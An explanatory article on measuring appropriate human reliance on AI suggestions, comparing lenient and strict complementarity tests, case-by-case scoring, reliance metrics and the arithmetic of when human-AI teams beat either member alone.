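# Appropriate reliance on AI suggestions: must a team match the better of human and AI, or beat it?

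## What are the lenient and the strict test?

Appropriate reliance is a term from research on human-AI decision-making, which studies how people make decisions when an AI offers suggestions. For example, a doctor may see software's proposed diagnosis when reading a scan, or a judge may see an estimate of a defendant's risk of re-offending before ruling on bail. The person makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Someone who accepts every suggestion will also accept the AI's mistakes, but ignoring them all means getting no help from it. Researchers call reliance appropriate when the person handles this well, but they disagree about what "well" means. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three different views in use, with little consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance.

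One way to judge whether a person relied on AI appropriately is to compare the accuracy of the final answers with that of the person working alone and the AI working alone. The lenient test requires the final answers to be at least as accurate as the better of the two. The strict test requires them to be more accurate than both. Most teams pass both tests or fail both. The results differ only when a team exactly equals its better member, and this case matters because there is a very easy way to achieve it.

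### Three accuracies

Both tests compare three accuracies, measured on the same set of cases with known answers. H, the accuracy of the human alone, is the share of cases the person answers correctly without help. A, the accuracy of the AI alone, is the share of its suggestions that are correct. T, the accuracy of the team, is the share of cases the person answers correctly after seeing the AI's suggestions. If the cases differed, a poor team could look good because it had easier ones.

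The better single agent is whichever scores higher, H or A, across the whole set of cases. The weaker agent may still be right on many cases that the stronger one gets wrong, and the team can beat the stronger agent only by following the weaker one on some of those cases.

Both tests also work with measures other than accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use expected payoffs, which suit tasks where one kind of mistake is worse than another. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use losses, where smaller numbers are better, so the inequalities are reversed.

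### Two ways to run the study

Most experiments have people answer first and revise afterwards. In the experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 participants each read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each review was genuine or fake. After each judgement, they saw the AI's verdict and could keep or change their answer. The first answers give H, the AI's verdicts give A and the final answers give T, so H and T come from the same people on the same cases. The design predates its use with AI, and psychologists who study how people take advice from other people call it the judge-advisor system.

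When the AI and the final decision are both wrong, either the AI's advice led the person to abandon a correct judgement or the person would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues wanted the person's first answer, given before seeing the advice, because the final answer alone isn't enough to distinguish these two failures, which differ ethically as well as statistically.

In the other design, the suggestion is on the screen from the start, and the person gives a single answer. T comes from these answers, but H has to come from another source, such as a second group of participants who work without the AI. Such a study can still apply both tests, since they need only the three averages, but it doesn't record who changed their mind.

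Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the answer-first design and 4 showed the advice from the start, so a few did both. The counts are lopsided partly because they included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, and several common measures cannot be computed without a first answer.

The choice of design may also affect T itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that people who see an AI's explanation before forming their own view may anchor on it. A hospital that shows the suggestion with the scan should therefore be careful with a T from an answer-first experiment.

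### The tests as inequalities

Write max(H, A) for the larger of H and A. Then:

- Lenient test: T ≥ max(H, A)
- Strict test: T > max(H, A)
- Augmentation: T > H

The strict test requires the team to beat both the human alone (T > H) and the AI alone (T > A). Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) write it this way in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and call the first condition human augmentation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same distinction between augmentation, where the person does better with the AI than without it, and synergy, where the pair does better than either alone.

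Suppose that a person gets 70% of cases right alone and the AI gets 80%. Three possible teams fare as follows.

| Team accuracy (T) | Augmentation (T > 70%) | Lenient test (T ≥ 80%) | Strict test (T > 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | yes | no | no |
| 80% | yes | yes | no |
| 84% | yes | yes | yes |

Whether the first team counts as a success depends on the baseline. Over a hundred cases, the person gets five more right with the AI than without it, which would count as a success in a study that compared only those two conditions. But the AI alone would have got another five right, so the person also held it back. In the second team, human review leaves accuracy no higher or lower than the AI's alone. Only the third team is more accurate than either member alone, with a net gain of four cases in a hundred over the AI.

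Real data contain both sorts of team. Campagner and colleagues analyse an experiment in which 21 medical professionals at the University Hospital of Siena classified heart traces with suggestions from a simulated AI. H was 59%, A was 70% and T was 66%, so the team showed augmentation but failed both tests. In another of their data sets, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. H was 77%, A was 73% and T was 80%, so the team showed augmentation and passed both tests.

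The endoscopists were better than their AI. When the person is better, any team that beats the person also beats the AI, so augmentation and the strict test are equivalent. They differ only when the AI is better than the person.

### Always following the better agent

A team can pass the lenient test every time by finding out which agent is more accurate overall and always going with that one. In the example, the person would accept all of the AI's suggestions, so the final answers would be the AI's and T would be exactly 80%. If the person were more accurate, they would ignore the AI, and T would equal H.

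The policy can never pass the strict test, because a team that always copies one of its members is only as accurate as that member. Fok and Weld make the same point about a person who defers to the AI purely on its track record. Guo and colleagues build it into their framework as a "rational baseline", the best expected score someone can get by always following either the AI's recommendations or the human's. This baseline equals the higher of the two agents' scores, and a team shows complementary performance when it scores above it. To do that, the person has to depart from the better agent on some cases and gain more than they lose by doing so.

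The lenient test requires very little judgement about individual cases. The person only has to know, or find out, who is better on average and act on it. Researchers disagree about whether accepting everything from a superior AI is appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues, writing about automation, considered it appropriate. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, they argued, always relying on the machine is appropriate because it raises performance. Raees and Papangelis write that a user who accepts all the suggestions of a very accurate system may perform well but is "merely complying with the system". In their view, the person must also be able to tell good advice from bad. The disagreement is partly about whether "appropriate" should describe the outcome or the skill behind it, which comparing accuracies cannot settle.

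### Where the two standards come from

Concern about relying too much or too little on automation predates modern AI. In a 1997 paper on people and automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the usual terms, "misuse" for relying on automation when one should not and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that the remedy is trust that matches what the automation can do, since too much trust tends to lead to misuse and too little to disuse.

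This gave the field terms for discussing reliance but no threshold for when it is appropriate. As Schemmer and colleagues observe, Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance but never defined appropriate reliance. Later writers on automation tied it to results. Talone, quoted in the same paper, defined it as the pattern of reliance "most likely to result in the best human-automation team performance". This definition sets no fixed threshold either, because the best achievable performance varies. Where nobody can tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones, the team does best by always following the better of human and machine.

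Psychologists had long compared groups of people with their average member and their best member. The second comparison is the strict test applied to all-human groups. In Fok and Weld's summary of that work, groups beat their average member on many kinds of problem, and in many cases they beat their best member too. Much depends on whether a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right, which is usually possible with a mathematical puzzle but not with a question of taste. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) names 2010 experiments by Bahrami and colleagues, on how pairs of people combine their perceptions, as a foundation for current research. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) traces the hope that a person and a computer might form such a pair to Joseph Licklider's 1960 essay on "man-computer symbiosis".

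The strict test entered the study of AI suggestions largely through *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Bansal and colleagues re-examined experiments that seemed to show the value of explainable AI, meaning systems that give some account of why they recommend what they do. The experiments showed augmentation, because people did better with the AI and its explanations than they did alone. But with one possible exception, the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In a study of nutrition judgements, the corresponding figures were 46%, 74% and 75%. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed that such research should aim for complementary performance, in which the team is more accurate than either the person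 or the AI alone, and they ran their own experiment with that aim.

Their reason comes from decision theory. They argue that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds utility to the decision-making. If the AI alone does as well as the team, the developer has no reason to pay for a person.

The argument is good when the developer is free to let the AI run by itself. It fits less well with the situations Bansal and colleagues start from, which are high-stakes decisions where full autonomy is too risky or where law and ethics forbid it. The developer is then choosing between a person with the AI and a person without it, and augmentation would be reason enough to deploy. Utility may also include things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as having someone who can be held to account. Fok and Weld call complementary performance "the holy grail", but they also write that where regulation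 requires human judgement and the AI is the better agent, it may be desirable for the team to perform comparably to the AI.

### What the literature calls them

That remark by Fok and Weld is about as close as the literature comes to the lenient test, which has no established name. "Lenient" and "strict" are descriptive labels. Most authors call the strict test "complementary performance", "complementarity" or "synergy". Ferrario and colleagues, who trace the idea to Bansal's group, note that "synergy" is another word for the same thing. Schemmer and colleagues go further and use the strict test to define appropriate reliance, so that reliance is appropriate if and only if T exceeds both H and A. By that definition, a person who always follows a 99% accurate machine and ends up 99% accurate has not relied on it appropriately, which is the opposite of Wang's verdict.

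Microsoft's (2024) guidance on generative AI describes a failure to meet the lenient standard. It lists, as one consequence of over-reliance and under-reliance, teams performing worse than either the user or the system working alone. It does not set a threshold for good reliance.

The strict test also appears as a design goal in work on supervising AI, where people rate a system's outputs with help from another AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects well-designed assistance to let the pair outperform either member. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) sets the same goal, but describes the ideal assistant as one that helps when it is correct and at least does no harm when it is incorrect. This sounds like the lenient test but is weaker. Suppose again that the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Over a hundred cases, the person alone gets 60 of the 80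 right where the AI is right, and 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. If the suggestions raise the 60 to 64 and leave the 10 unchanged, the assistant has helped when correct and done no harm when incorrect, but the team's accuracy is 74%, six points below the AI's.

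## Can a single answer show appropriate reliance?

The lenient and strict tests can't be applied to a single answer, which is either right or wrong, because H, A and T are shares of a whole set of cases. Suppose a radiologist accepts the software's suggestion on one scan and it turns out to be correct. Nobody can tell from that scan alone whether the radiologist does better with the software than without it, or whether the software would do better by itself.

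It is still possible to make the comparison on each case separately, and some researchers do. The tests then demand something quite different.

### The tests on one case

For each case, three digits can record whether the person's first answer, the AI's suggestion and the final answer, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). The pattern 101, for instance, means that the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept their answer.

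A single case passes the strict test only if the final answer is better than both the first answer and the suggestion. Nothing is better than a right answer, so both must have been wrong, which leaves only 001. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the person would have to abandon a view that the AI had just confirmed. 001 is less strange when there are more options. For example, a doctor who suspects influenza and sees the software suggest dengue may look again and find that the patient has a cold. But requiring a team to beat both its members on every case would be absurd, because a single right answer from either member would make the team fail.

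The lenient test on a single case requires the final answer to be right whenever the first answer or the suggestion was right. This sounds modest, but over many cases it is not. Take again the person who gets 70% of cases right and the AI that gets 80%, and suppose that their answers to a hundred cases overlap like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

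Judged on averages, the team needs 80 right answers to pass the lenient test and 81 to pass the strict one. Applied case by case, the lenient test requires the team to be right on all 90 cases where the person, the AI or both were right. The person must switch to the AI's answer on all 20 cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own on all 10 where only they are right. That takes perfect discrimination, the ability to always tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A team with 84 right answers passes the strict test on averages, but it missed at least six cases that the person or the AI got right.

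So the lenient test applied to each case is harder to pass than the strict test applied to averages, if each agent is sometimes right where the other is wrong. If the AI were right whenever the person was, accepting every suggestion would pass the lenient test both case by case and on average. In the example, accepting every suggestion passes on average but fails on ten cases.

### A theorem about choosing between two answers

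A theorem from June 2026 depends on which of these readings one adopts. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) considers selectors, which are procedures that choose either the person's answer or the AI's in each case. Ferrario uses "reliance" to mean exactly this behaviour, where a person only ever accepts the AI's suggestion or keeps their own answer. The theorem states that selectors cannot achieve complementarity, however good the two sets of answers are and however well the selector chooses.

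If this were true of the strict test as most experimenters use it, the theorem would make it mathematically impossible for a team to beat both the human and the AI. Researchers have spent years trying to help people judge when to accept an AI's advice, partly in the hope that teams would do this.

It doesn't, because Ferrario uses another definition of complementarity. The paper measures performance by loss, which is zero for a perfect answer and larger for a worse one, and it sets out two ways of calculating a team's advantage:

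- On averages: take the person's average loss and the AI's average loss, choose the smaller, and subtract the team's average loss.
- Case by case: on each case, take the smaller of the person's loss and the AI's loss. Average these figures and subtract the team's average loss.

Either way, the team shows complementarity if the result is greater than zero. Ferrario presents the calculation on averages as the established one, then uses the case-by-case version for the rest of the paper. The case-by-case version is the harder standard because the advantage it gives is never larger than the advantage on averages. The two advantages are equal only if one agent does at least as well as the other on every case, in which case a selector would gain nothing by switching between them.

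Under the case-by-case definition, a selector's advantage can be zero but never positive. On each case, the selector picks one of the two available answers, so its loss is at least as large as the smaller of the two losses. Since this holds on every case, it also holds on average.

Two cases are enough to show that the result does not carry over to averages.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
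| Person alone | right | wrong | 50% |
| AI alone | wrong | right | 50% |
| Selector | right | right | 100% |

The selector only repeats answers that the person or the AI has given, and it is twice as accurate as either. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the selector's advantage on averages is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so it passes the strict test, but its advantage case by case is 0 − 0 = 0. Ferrario gives a similar example and accepts that such a selector counts as complementary on averages, while the case-by-case standard classes it only as optimal selection. The theorem is therefore correct, but the conclusion that reliance cannot produce complementarity does not apply to the strict test.

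Ferrario considers both standards legitimate. He argues that averages may be enough when the stakes are lower and the alternative to the team is to use one agent for everything. The case-by-case standard suits medical diagnosis, court decisions and the monitoring of safety-critical systems, where individual errors matter. A team can beat both members on average and still do worse in every case than the better of their two answers. For example, on two price estimates, the person's losses might be 0 and 4, the AI's 4 and 0, and the team's 1 and 1. The team's average loss is half that of either member, but one member had the exact price each time.

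When answers are just right or wrong, a team cannot do worse than an available answer on every case unless it is never right. It can do worse on some cases, as with the team that gets 84 right when the doctor or the software was right on 90. But high stakes don't obviously make the harder standard the right one for deciding whether to have a team. A hospital can choose its doctors, the software or both together, but not an adviser who always knows which of the two is right. Six missed diagnoses are a good reason to improve the team, but not to replace it with the software, which alone would miss ten of the same 90.

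According to Ferrario's paper, a team can beat both the person and the AI on a single case only by producing an answer that neither of them gave. With numerical estimates, averaging can be enough. If the person estimates 90, the AI estimates 110 and the truth is 100, the average beats both. Combining the two estimates works only when the person's estimates differ from the AI's in a direction that corrects the AI's errors.

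When the forecasts are probabilities of a yes-or-no event, however, Ferrario proves that no compromise between them can beat the better one on a single case under the usual ways of scoring probabilities. Suppose the person puts the chance of a tumour at 60% and the AI puts it at 80%. The ideal forecast was 100% if there is a tumour and 0% if there isn't, so any figure between 60% and 80% is further from it than one of the two original forecasts. To beat both, the team would have to go beyond them, say to 90%. In Ferrario's simulations this sometimes improved results overall, but a few confident mistakes could cancel many small gains.

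### Eight patterns, three ways of scoring

Most experiments on AI advice ask people to accept or reject a suggestion, so the more common problem is how to score their choices. When researchers record the person's first answer, each case falls into one of eight patterns. Raees and Papangelis list these patterns in a table, with their labels under each of the three views in their review. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), published two years earlier, contains a similar table.

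| Pattern (first answer, AI, final answer) | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |
| 001 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
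| 100 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | under-reliance | not scored | detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial reliance |

Of the 22 studies in the review, 10 took the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness view and 2 the dominance view. The traditional view is more common in older studies. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023, and Federico Cabitza and colleagues published the dominance view the same year.

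In the traditional column, a pattern counts as appropriate reliance if and only if the final answer is right. The share of cases with appropriate reliance is therefore just T, the team's accuracy. The traditional view adds only a division of the errors into over-reliance, where the AI was wrong too, and under-reliance, where the AI was right. Because it ignores the person's first answer, it counts 000, where the person would have been wrong anyway, as over-reliance just as much as 100, where the person gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. It also counts 001 as appropriate reliance, although the person ended up following neither the AI nor their own first judgement.

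Researchers do not use "over-reliance" consistently. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define the measure as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones after the AI's advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements. This definition covers 100 (right first answer, wrong advice, wrong final answer) but leaves out 000 (all three wrong), which their table includes. Thirteen of the 22 studies reported some measure of over-reliance, and readers comparing their rates need to check what each study counted.

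The dominance view concerns how technology influences people, for better or worse. Each of its labels combines what the person did with whether it turned out well, which leads to odd names such as "beneficial over-reliance" for 011, where the person gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the dominance view uses odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event under two conditions, while the appropriateness view uses proportions.

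None of the three views is equivalent to applying the lenient test to each case. Patterns 010, 100 and 110 fail that test because somebody had the right answer and the team ended up with a wrong one, but 000 passes because nobody had the right answer to begin with. Only 001 passes the strict test on a single case, and the appropriateness view doesn't score that pattern.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

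Schemmer and colleagues concentrate on the four patterns in which the person and the AI start out with different answers and one of them is right. They calculate two scores. Writing N(011) for the number of cases with the pattern 011, and so on:

- Relative AI reliance = N(011) / [N(011) + N(010)]
- Relative self-reliance = N(101) / [N(101) + N(100)]

Relative AI reliance is how often the person accepted the AI's correction when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair the "appropriateness of reliance", which is a matter of degree. They define "appropriate reliance" by the strict test, so any pair of scores that lets a team pass that test counts as appropriate.

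They left out the other four patterns for two reasons. If the person's first answer, the AI's suggestion and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the first answer and the suggestion match but the final answer differs, they doubt that "reliance" is the right word. In their view, a team that gets from two wrong answers to a right one has collaborated. They accept that such cases matter for whether a team can beat both the person and the AI.

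This reasoning fits yes-or-no questions better than questions with several options. In a later experiment, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people without medical training to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers used the two scores to compare an AI trained on data with too many dengue cases with one trained on balanced data. They found that the imbalance disrupted people's ability to match their reliance to the AI's performance. They repeat the warning that one cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. But with three diseases, the participant and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. Someone who changes from influenza to dengue on the AI's advice, when the patient has a cold, has clearly relied on the AI. Neither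 score counts this case, because its pattern is 000.

When people either keep their own answer or take the AI's, the two scores together can distinguish between teams with the same T. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the person gets 70 right and the AI 80. If the person accepts every suggestion, T is 80%, relative AI reliance is 1 and relative self-reliance is 0. Another person with the same first answers might refuse all 10 suggestions that would replace a right answer with a wrong one, but accept only 10 of the 20 useful corrections. This person also gets 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 cases right, with a relative AI reliance of 0.5 and a relative self-reliance of 1. Both teams pass the lenient test and fail the strict one, but only the second person shows any sign of telling good suggestions from bad.

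Neither score means much without the other. A person can get perfect relative self-reliance by never changing an answer, or perfect relative AI reliance by always switching to the AI's. Someone who switched at random on 30% of disagreements would tend towards 0.3 for relative AI reliance and 0.7 for relative self-reliance, a sum of 1. On yes-or-no questions, a sum clearly above 1 is therefore a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad.

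This casts some doubt on how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted part of their hotel-review experiment. They chose the reviews so that exactly half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Half the participants saw only the verdict, and the others also saw highlighted words that had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
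| Accuracy before advice (H) | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| AI accuracy (A) | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after advice (T) | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the high relative self-reliance in the first group as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two scores add up to about 101%, which means these participants switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (about 28% of those disagreements) as when it was right (about 30%). The gap is smaller than the standard error of either score. They mostly stuck to their answers, whatever the quality of the advice. With the highlighted words, people switched on 39% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 31% of those where it was wrong, so they distinguished right from wrong advice somewhat better. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance could easily have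 been due to chance.

In the group with highlighted words, T was slightly higher than both H and A, but the difference from H was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues therefore concluded that their participants had not achieved appropriate reliance. The scores showed a change in how people used the advice, even though there was no clear sign that the team had outperformed both of its members.

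### Judging the outcome or the strategy

All these scores depend on how each case turned out. Fok and Weld think this is the wrong basis for calling someone's reliance appropriate, and they distinguish two meanings of the term. Under outcome-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately by accepting the AI's suggestion when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Under strategy-graded reliance, they do so by accepting the suggestion when the AI would be expected to do better than them, and rejecting it otherwise.

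They raise two objections to grading by outcome. It is post hoc, because nobody can know whether the reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. A patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has bad luck did not choose badly. It is also nondeterministic, meaning that the same behaviour in the same situation can receive different grades. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Accepting the AI's prediction then counts as appropriate for the first applicant and inappropriate for the second, though the loan officer had no way to tell them apart.

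In their clearest example, a person who has been right 60% of the time works with an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and accepts the AI's suggestion, which later turns out to be wrong. This was over-reliance if judged by its outcome, but most people would agree that it was appropriate as a strategy. If a single answer can show appropriate reliance at all, we have to judge it together with what the person knew, or could have known, when giving it.

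Everything then depends on what goes into the expectation. Fok and Weld list several possibilities:

- People may know only the past accuracy of each agent, and should then always follow the one with the better record.
- They may also know in what kind of case the AI fails. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, because they know that snow misleads it.
- They may know which of the AI's answers to distrust. If it rarely raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a problem, it makes sense to accept its alarms and check its all-clears.
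- They may learn something from the AI's explanation, though Fok and Weld argue that this rarely helps unless the explanation lets people check the answer itself.

When more information is available than the overall record, a good strategy can pass the strict test. Strategy grading is therefore not a third standard that could replace the two tests, because a good strategy can satisfy either one, depending on the information available.

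Judging reliance by expected accuracy doesn't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld acknowledge that the team's performance may drop if people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI. It is also unclear whose expectation counts. If it is the person's own, an overconfident doctor who rejects every suggestion counts as relying appropriately. If it is that of someone well informed, the grader has to know how accurate the doctor and the AI are on cases of that kind. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of following the AI and treat the ability to tell cases apart separately.

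### Avery and Blake

Fok and Weld also describe two people with equally good reliance and very different results. Avery and Blake each classify images into 1,000 categories, with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. The AI's explanations are so easy to check that both can always tell when it is correct. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise work out their own. If their accuracy is the same on the images that the AI gets wrong, the expected results are:

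- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

When reliance is graded by outcome, both people rely on the AI almost perfectly, yet one team is right 82% of the time and the other 55%. With so many categories, a person can reject a wrong suggestion and choose a different wrong answer, and this counts as appropriate reliance. Blake will do so on about 45 of every 100 images. That could not happen on a yes-or-no question, because rejecting the wrong answer means giving the right one.

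The example is a good warning against using reliance as a substitute for accuracy, but a weaker objection to grading by outcome. The 27-point gap exists because Avery is much better at classifying images, and a measure of reliance is not supposed to capture that skill. Grading by strategy would not separate the two either, since both always follow whoever is more likely to be right. Both teams also pass the strict test. Avery gains two points from the AI and Blake gains five, because Blake, working alone, would have misclassified more of the images the AI gets right.

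### What can be said for grading by outcome

Fok and Weld grant that outcome grading has one advantage. Researchers can apply it as soon as they know the right answers, without having to reconstruct what a participant knew or work out what a sensible person would have expected.

Their two objections are also much weaker over many cases. Always accepting the advice of the 99.999% accurate AI would count as inappropriate about once in 100,000 cases, so the policy would still be graded as nearly perfect. In the loan example, if nine out of ten applicants with identical details repay, an officer who accepts the AI's prediction for all of them will be graded as appropriate about 90% of the time, and no policy based on those details could expect to do better. Grading by outcome is unfair to the officer on individual loans, but it ranks policies correctly. However, one cannot treat the other 10%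 as the officer's mistakes. For the same reason, Schemmer and colleagues regard a perfect pair of scores as a theoretical goal that people will probably never reach in practice.

Schemmer and colleagues justify grading each case by distinguishing random AI errors, which have no pattern a person could notice, from systematic ones, which do, like the camera's trouble with snow. If the AI made only random errors, there would be no reason to judge its advice case by case. But a person can learn to spot systematic errors, so it is reasonable to fault someone who accepts the AI's answer in those cases. Outcome grades therefore reflect people's judgement best when a large share of the AI's errors are systematic.

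Measures that grade reliance by outcome are of little use where no one can say what the right answer was. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed these measures mainly for classification tasks, while the output of generative AI often has no fixed correct answer. Grading by strategy has the same problem, because showing that the AI was likely to do better than the person on a certain kind of case requires evidence of how accurate each has been on similar cases, and that evidence usually consists of outcomes.

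## What must happen when the person and the AI disagree?

Besides grading people's reliance, the eight patterns of right and wrong answers show which cases put the team ahead of or behind the human or the AI alone. Each of the three accuracies is the combined share of four patterns, so subtracting the human's or the AI's accuracy from the team's leaves only the cases where one was right and the other was wrong.

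### The two identities

Write p(101) for the share of all cases in which the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right, and so on for the other patterns. Then:

- H = p(100) + p(101) + p(110) + p(111)
- A = p(010) + p(011) + p(110) + p(111)
- T = p(001) + p(011) + p(101) + p(111)

To compare the team with the AI, subtract A from T. Both contain p(011) and p(111), which cancel. To compare the team with the person, subtract H from T, and p(101) and p(111) cancel. Grouping what remains gives:

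- T − A = [p(101) − p(010)] + [p(001) − p(110)]
- T − H = [p(011) − p(100)] + [p(001) − p(110)]

The first bracket in T − A covers cases where the person kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and it is positive if they were right to do so more often than wrong. The first bracket in T − H covers cases where the person switched to the AI's answer, and it is positive if they corrected more mistakes of their own than they adopted from the AI. The last bracket, which is the same in both lines, covers cases where the first answer and the suggestion were both right but the final answer was wrong, or both wrong but the final answer was right. People seldom make such changes.

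A team passes the lenient test if both differences are at least zero, and the strict test if both are above zero. The identities depend only on counts of cases, so they hold for any number of options and regardless of the person's reasons.

In the earlier example, the person is right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI on 80. Only the AI is right on 20 cases, and only the person on 10. Suppose that in these 30 cases the person accepts 17 of the 20 useful corrections and resists 7 of the 10 harmful ones. Rejecting the AI's answer was right 7 times and wrong 3 times, so the team gets 4 more cases right than the AI alone. Accepting it was right 17 times and wrong 3 times, so the team gets 14 more right than the person alone, and T is 84%.

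### Accepting a fixed share of suggestions

Now suppose the person cannot tell which suggestions are good. Whenever the AI disagrees with them, they accept its answer with probability r, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise keep their own. When the AI agrees with them, they keep their answer.

Write p(11) for the share of cases where both start out right, p(01) where only the AI is right and p(10) where only the person is. The team gets all of the first group, a fraction r of the second and a fraction 1 − r of the third:

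T = p(11) + r × p(01) + (1 − r) × p(10)

Since A = p(11) + p(01) and H = p(11) + p(10), this is the same as:

T = rA + (1 − r)H

So T is a weighted average of H and A, and on average over many cases it can't exceed the larger of the two. If H is 70% and A is 80%, accepting half of the disputed suggestions gives 75%, and the person can match the AI only by accepting all of them.

To do better, the person has to refuse wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones, and the identities say how much higher. Leaving aside the cases where the two agree, the team matches the AI when:

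(share of wrong suggestions refused) / (share of right suggestions refused) ≥ p(01) / p(10)

Here both shares refer only to disagreements in which either the person or the AI is right. In the example, p(01) is twice p(10), so to match the AI, the person's refusal rate must be at least twice as high for wrong suggestions as for right ones. Someone who refuses 60% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones can tell them apart to some extent, but reaches an accuracy of 60 + 12 + 6 = 78%, below the AI's.

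### More adherence can raise accuracy by itself

The formula also means that when the AI is the better agent, T rises with r. A person who goes from accepting 20% of disputed suggestions to 80% raises T from 72% to 78% without learning anything about when the AI is right. An experimenter who measured only accuracy might conclude that an explanation or a new interface had improved people's judgement when it had only made them more compliant.

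Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse this problem for yes-or-no decisions in which the person sees the suggestion from the start. There is no first answer in such a study, so they work with adherence, the share of all suggestions that the person follows. Refusing a suggestion means giving the opposite answer. If the person can't distinguish right from wrong suggestions, the expected accuracy at adherence a is:

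T = aA + (1 − a)(1 − A)

If an AI is right 70% of the time, following half of its suggestions gives 50% accuracy, following nine in ten gives 66%, and following all of them gives 70%. Again, accuracy rises steadily with adherence but never exceeds the AI's.

They imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this AI. The first lowers adherence from 50% to 30%, and every suggestion people still follow is correct. The second raises adherence to 90%, but the few suggestions people reject are also all correct, so every rejection is a mistake. A table of accuracies would show the two as equally effective.

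Schoeffer and colleagues' condition for beating the AI is that correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. This is a simpler form of the identity for T − A, because without a first answer from the person, 101 and 001 both count as correct overrides, and 010 and 110 both count as wrong ones. The identity for T − H has no version that works without a first answer. This matters because they define complementarity as doing better than the AI alone. If the person is better than the AI, a team could meet that definition and still do worse than the person alone.

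They also apply the condition to data from earlier experiments. In one by Liu and colleagues, participants followed about 86% of the suggestions of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. They overrode it correctly in 4.1% of all cases and wrongly in 10.0%, so their accuracy was about six points lower than the AI's. In an experiment of Schoeffer's own, the AI was right 57.1% of the time. Participants who saw no explanation overrode it correctly in 21.4% of all cases and wrongly in 19.0%, so their accuracy was 2.4 points higher than the AI's, even though they followed half of its wrong suggestions.

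A small lead over the AI can also come from luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who follows 7 of 10 suggestions at random, when 7 of the 10 are right, has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. The chance can be higher for people who follow nearly every suggestion. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and a person refuses 5 suggestions at random, the chance is about 31%, because only three of the five refusals need to fall on wrong suggestions.

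### Human correction and algorithmic correction

Campagner and colleagues give names to the first bracket in each identity. Human correction holds when p(101) > p(010), meaning that a final answer that sides with the person against the AI is more likely to be right than wrong. Algorithmic correction holds when p(011) > p(100), meaning that the person gains more than they lose by switching to the AI's answer.

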